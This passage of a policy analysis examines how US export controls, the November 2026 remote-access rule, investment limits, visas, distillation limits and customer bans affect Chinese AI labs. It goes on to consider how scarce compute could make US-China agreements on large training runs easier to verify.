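Chinese companies get round sales licences by smuggling, by renting chips abroad and, for about a year, by buying through foreign subsidiaries. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls from the last days of the Biden administration. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said this allowed overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence, according to a news story on the investor site Stockopedia. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes the June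 2026 correction, under which any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence, wherever in the world it wants the chips.

A refusal cuts a lab's chip purchases immediately but weakens its models only later, because the lab keeps the chips it already has. Chipmakers bear most of the cost. In 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion a year and expected it to grow about 50% a year, according to RCR Wireless' *Tencent Cloud expands support for Chinese AI chips*. At that rate it would reach $75 billion in 2026, more than half of what Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to spend on all AI infrastructure that year, so Huang's figure is probably too high.

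### Chipmaking tools and memory

Controls on foreign high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools, including ASML's best lithography machines, limit how many chips China can make for itself.

When a factory such as TSMC makes an advanced chip for a designer that Washington has not approved, American rules presume that it is a data-centre AI chip, which needs a licence. A rule that took effect in November 2026 further limits Chinese designers who use foreign factories by removing some of the ways to rebut that presumption. TSMC has since suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and steered them towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are many years old, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

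The evidence of an effect is strong, since SMIC's best process trails TSMC's and Huawei depends on stockpiled and smuggled memory. Practitioners at the Shanghai conference that Graylin and colleagues attended said Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones.

Chinese companies stockpiled memory before the December 2024 controls, and that supply has lasted about two years. It is the main reason the controls are taking so long to work.

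Tool controls also become less effective as China builds its own equipment. Graylin cites congressional projections that China will make chips equal to the H200 in 2028. Much of the cost of the controls falls on allies, whose companies sell the tools and memory. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that American senators have proposed compelling the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. The proposal suggests that some in Congress expect the two countries to refuse otherwise.

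### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese lab could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia. Rented Blackwell chips have been the most important source of compute for China's frontier training.

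The new rule took effect on 19 November. It has two main parts, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out in detail:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China.
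- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports the shipments.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s. The limit appears to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

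That is enough to serve a modest product or run small experiments, but far too little to train a frontier model. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 in 2024 used 2.788 million chip-hours, which would take 760 H100s about five months. A run using as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 would take the same chips about 60 years.

Tencent and Alibaba reported earnings that week, and both said the rule would matter more for training models than for serving them. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, sees no impact on the company's cloud business, which mostly runs finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would take longer to train, adding, "It sets everyone back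 in China."

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, suggested that growth in cloud revenue could slow to between 30 and 45 percent, from 53 percent in the latest quarter, before recovering by 2028. He thought it was too early to judge the effect on Alibaba's Qwen models. He also said that Alibaba's T-Head chips could already train very large models, though the company plans to list T-Head in Hong Kong, which gives it a reason to praise the chips. The rule could also affect Alibaba's plans for data centres abroad, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

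The companies' budgets are better evidence than their statements. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may now move up to half of that to Chinese suppliers, according to ChinaTechNews. By the earlier estimate, Huawei chips cost about twice as much per year of use as Nvidia's for the same computing power. If Tencent moved the full half, it would lose about a quarter of the computing power it had planned to get, or half if Chinese chipmakers can't fill the order.

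One person familiar with the matter also expects Tencent's total spending to fall next year. If chips are the limiting input, we would expect a rich company that can't get them to spend less. But Tencent's capital expenditure of 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter already exceeded its net profit of 65.1 billion, so it might have cut back even if it could get enough chips.

Labs that trained abroad are more exposed. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, which would delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, to about mid-2027. It is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Constantin. European capacity may not help much, because the threshold applies worldwide. Zhipu has partly switched on a data centre of its own that uses Chinese chips.

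Front companies are a more serious workaround. American officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted Nvidia chips to China, and The Business Times cites a New York Times report that another company, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, which ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent run on a huge scale. Inspectors would therefore have to check what a chip is used for as well as who rents it. Stan reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) that Washington may use import restrictions, new licence rules or blacklisting against countries that tolerate evasion.

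Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions", which is a weaker threat to an operator that plans to buy no more American chips. Morrison Foerster also considers BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. The full effect therefore depends on enforcement, and should be visible in Chinese models from about mid-2027.

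Southeast Asian data centres bear much of the rule's cost. The price of renting a B300 fell 7 percent from the end of October, to $7.19 an hour, and Asian operators are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Rents also fall when newer chips arrive, so the rule may not have caused the whole drop. The diplomatic damage is harder to measure. The rule came out the day President Trump left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

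### Outbound investment

American limits on outbound investment reduce the capital available to Chinese developers. President Biden's order of August 2023 banned some American investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology and required investors to notify the government of others. These rules took effect in January 2025.

Much of the order's effect came before the order itself. Wang reports that international firms split off their Chinese businesses or left the country in anticipation. But the foreign share of Chinese venture deals had been falling since 2018, so the order sped up a retreat that had already begun.

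There is little sign that losing American money now limits the best labs. DeepSeek raised most of its June round from its founder and two Chinese companies. Labs that can list in Hong Kong have another workaround, because the 2025 American rules exempt publicly traded shares. Typical start-ups have neither option and have had to turn to state funds with short deadlines and buy-back clauses.

Investors bear the main cost of the limits. An American fund's stake in Zhipu would have risen about ninefold in value between January and July. The limits may also strengthen the Chinese state's hold on its AI industry, because state investors replaced many of the foreign investors who left.

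### Visas and recruitment

Immigration policy affects talent. Visa restrictions send researchers to Chinese labs, whereas the other measures, such as chip controls, withhold inputs from them. A researcher who moves from an American lab to a Chinese one weakens the first, strengthens the second, and takes along knowledge of unpublished methods.

The best evidence of what openness achieves comes from the 100 China-educated researchers that Sheehan and Zhuang tracked. Ten of them moved to Chinese institutions in about six years, or about 1.7 percent a year. At twice that rate, about 19 would have moved. Nine more returnees would not change China's total number of researchers much, but even a few can matter, since one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot.

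Nobody has yet measured the effect of recent restrictions such as the proposed H-1B fee. The effect will probably take years to appear. Moonshot's strongest model came three years after Yang founded the company in 2023. A student the United States turns away today might lead a Chinese lab in the 2030s, or go to Britain or Singapore instead.

Chinese recruiters can partly offset an open American immigration policy by offering grants and senior posts. An open policy also carries a security risk, because some of the researchers it admits may take American methods home. A closed policy would probably do the United States more harm. More than half of the authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference took their first degree in China, and American labs recruit from that group.

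### Limits on distillation

Limits on distillation reduce the supply of training data from stronger models. So far, companies have imposed most of these limits themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic look for and close suspicious accounts, and they hide their models' raw reasoning. US officials have warned that some forms of distillation could violate intellectual property protections, according to International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026).

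These limits take effect faster than any other measure available to outsiders. They seem to have slowed Zhipu and Moonshot within months, but Moonshot worked around them just as quickly by switching to models from Google and Meta.

Hiding a model's reasoning prevents honest customers from checking how it reached its answer. Stricter account checks burden academics and small companies, which also use distillation. Keeping the best models private, as Anthropic did with Mythos, is the fastest option, but the developer loses the revenue from them.

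### Access to foreign customers

Foreign governments can reduce Chinese labs' revenue, and with it their capital, by banning Chinese models outright or only from government use. In July 2026 there were signs that the Trump administration might ban leading Chinese models, according to *Reported US Push Against Chinese AI Reflects Anxiety* (2026), a summary of an Axios report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Washington can also compete for Chinese labs' customers. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited consortia to propose packages of American AI technology for export under the American AI Exports Program, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

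Wang considers access to customers the strongest lever available to outsiders, and some evidence supports this. In February, Chinese models processed more text than American ones on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Graylin found that Chinese users pay little for text models, so foreign demand has become the main source of growth.

The sums are still small. Chinese models together earn about $10.7 billion a year. If half of that came from abroad and half of those foreign customers joined a boycott, Chinese developers would lose about $2.7 billion, or 2 percent of this year's planned spending on AI infrastructure. The indirect loss could be much larger for a lab such as MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue abroad. Its shares have traded at more than 100 times its annual revenue, a price investors pay only if they expect rapid growth.

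Open-weight models make a ban hard to enforce. An American company that downloads Qwen and runs it on its own servers pays Alibaba little or nothing, so banning this use would hurt the American company more than Alibaba. Chinese labs can also sell to countries that don't join the ban. Twenty-nine countries, including Indonesia and Brazil, have signed the founding agreement of a Chinese-led AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai.

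A ban would take effect slowly, as labs use up money they have already raised. It would be expensive for users, since leading Chinese models cost far less per task than the best American ones. Beijing might produce part of the same effect by restricting exports of advanced Chinese models, which Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July it was considering. However, lab leaders told Graylin they felt no pressure to stop publishing their models.

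### How the diagnosis changes the ranking

The model of a lab with a budget and a chip ration can compare these measures. Assume again that chips and researchers each cost 1 per unit and that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, so the lab mostly needs both. Output is then 2KL/(K + L), where K is chips and L is researchers. Consider three labs:

- The chip-bound lab has a budget of 1.1 and a ration of 0.1 units of chips. It hires one unit of researchers.
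- The money-bound lab has a budget of 0.4 and a ration of 0.3, which it doesn't use up. It buys 0.2 units of each input.
- The skill-bound lab has a budget of 1.1 and a ration of 1, but it can find only 0.1 units of suitable researchers. It buys one unit of chips.

The table gives the change in each lab's output.

| Measure | Chip-bound lab | Money-bound lab | Skill-bound lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the chip ration | −47.5% | −6.3% | −8.3% |
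| Cut the budget by a fifth | −2.5% | −20% | −2.5% |
| Hire away a fifth of the researchers, with no replacements | −2.2% | −4% | −18.5% |
| Abolish the chip ration | about +200% | 0 | 0 |

Since June, DeepSeek has resembled the chip-bound lab. Investment limits would barely affect it, because a smaller budget would only mean fewer researchers, and it already has more than its chips can keep busy. The typical Chinese start-up is closer to the money-bound lab, so limits on investment or foreign sales would hurt it most. The UAE resembles the skill-bound lab, so American licences for the Gulf probably matter less for Emirati models than the supply of experienced engineers does.

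The results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution. If it were 2, halving the ration would reduce the chip-bound lab's output by about 10 percent, while cutting its budget by a fifth would reduce it by 17 percent. Someone who believes Chinese engineers can easily make up for missing chips should therefore favour investment limits over chip controls, even for a lab with a strict ration.

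Some analysts who think money is the limiting input favor selling China more chips to drain its scarce funds, but this is a weak argument. The 879,000 chips that Washington approved by May would have cost about $15.6 billion if most were H200s. But a lab buys a chip only if the chip is worth its price, so the sale can't make the lab worse off. Sales would hurt Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers only once they can make enough chips to meet demand, which they can't do yet.

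Chinese chips also reduce the output a lab loses to a ration. Suppose the chip-bound lab can buy as many of them as it likes at twice the price of Nvidia's for the same computing power. It then spends part of its budget on about 0.25 units of them and produces 0.41, compared with 0.18 without them and 0.55 with no ration. The ration cuts the lab's output by 67 percent when it can't buy Chinese chips and by 25 percent when it can.

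The premium on smuggled or rented chips follows the same pattern, because no lab would pay three times the official price if it could get the same computing power from Huawei for twice the official price. Sales licences and the remote access rule therefore depend for much of their effect on the controls on tools and memory, which keep Chinese chips scarce.

### Objections to the controls

The most common objection to export controls is that they speed up China's chip industry. Tencent's Lau predicted this effect in November, and the new budgets are consistent with his prediction. Tencent may spend more with Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, and ByteDance plans to spend more on its own chip designs. Having more customers also gives Huawei more reports of faults in its software.

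The reply to this objection is that a lack of tools and memory now limits Chinese chipmakers, which already sell everything they can make. Beijing also started its Big Fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad American chip controls, and restricted Nvidia imports when Washington was willing to allow them, so some of the push towards domestic chips would have happened without the controls. The objection is stronger over a longer period, because steady orders pay for research and new factories. Critics whom Graylin cites add that successful workarounds would outlast the controls, which Washington can reverse at any time.

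Export controls also push Chinese labs to become more efficient, but these labs publish most of their methods, so American labs benefit too. The exceptions are methods suited to weak chips, such as a better way to link thousands of Huawei Ascend chips, which help only labs that use such chips.

Graylin heard a third objection in Shanghai, that labs short of chips cut corners on safety testing. But Graylin also found that Chinese labs treat safety mainly as compliance with government rules, which focus on controlling information. A lab with that attitude would probably use extra chips for training. The objection would be much stronger if a lab offered to reserve chips for testing and let outsiders verify that it had done so.

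The effect of American controls depends partly on Beijing's own import restrictions, so loosening or tightening sales licences affects Chinese labs less than American exporters or supporters of the controls hope. However, Beijing has tolerated labs renting compute abroad. The remote access rule closes this channel, which Chinese policy had left open, so there is good reason to expect it to have more effect than another change to sales licences would.

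The case for controls is that they gain time. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes its chairman, John Moolenaar, who expects the November rule to "help protect America's lead in the AI race". Graylin thinks the controls do hinder work at the frontier, but that Chinese adaptation has made further tightening less effective. The calculation with Chinese chips gives some support to both views, because a ration hurts badly while domestic chips are scarce and has less effect as they become easier to buy.

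### Checking agreements on large training runs

Scarce compute also makes agreements between governments easier to check. If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size without telling each other, each could detect cheating more easily because large training runs need many chips.

DeepSeek got about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second from each chip when training V3. Grok 4's training run took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At DeepSeek's rate, a run that size would need about 170,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. With Blackwell chips at 2 kilowatts each, it would draw roughly 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide if the chips are in one place.

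The more chips a country has, the more accurately inspectors must count them to rule out a hidden run. At the end of 2025 Chinese developers had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so a hidden run of this size would take 6 percent of the total, or about 170,000. Inspectors who could count the chips to within 5 percent would miss at most 140,000, which is too few for the run. If the total were 10 million, the same 5 percent error could miss 500,000, enough for almost three hidden runs.

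Today's estimates are nowhere near that accurate. Those for China's total compute range from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, a gap wide enough to hide about 17 such runs. A real agreement would therefore need records from chipmakers and data centres, as well as inspections.

Foreign governments can get such records more easily for foreign chips. Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers know how much they produce, and data centre operators abroad know who rents the chips. Only Chinese companies have the full records for Chinese chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents this year, enough for about five runs of this size. As China's own production grows, an agreement will depend more on access that Beijing would have to grant.

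The controls help this kind of checking by keeping the number of chips down, but hinder it by encouraging smuggling, which leaves some chips off inspectors' lists. The November rule requires overseas data centres to identify their Chinese users, which would help verification, but if it drives training back into China, foreigners will see less of that training. Allowing some rented compute in return for monitoring might make large runs easier to check than cutting it off would. A Senate proposal to track chips could also help.

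Better methods also weaken any limit that counts only operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the run that takes 170,000 chips today would take about 19,000 in two years. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly or combine it with tests of what models can do.

Graylin found some Chinese interest in testing. Several people at the Shanghai conference, unprompted, supported an international standard for safety evaluation modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Participants in one session proposed shared test suites and a common vocabulary for incidents, citing the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on avoiding naval incidents at sea as a precedent. But the Chinese participants doubted that the United States would keep its promises.

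The United States has concessions it could offer in exchange for inspections. Graylin most often heard requests to remove Chinese companies from American sanctions and export-control lists. Access to TSMC also came up, as a more achievable request than access to ASML's best machines. Access to TSMC would be worth less to China once its own factories can make comparable chips. If the congressional projection of an H200-class Chinese chip in 2028 is right, the United States has about two years to trade that access for inspections on good terms.
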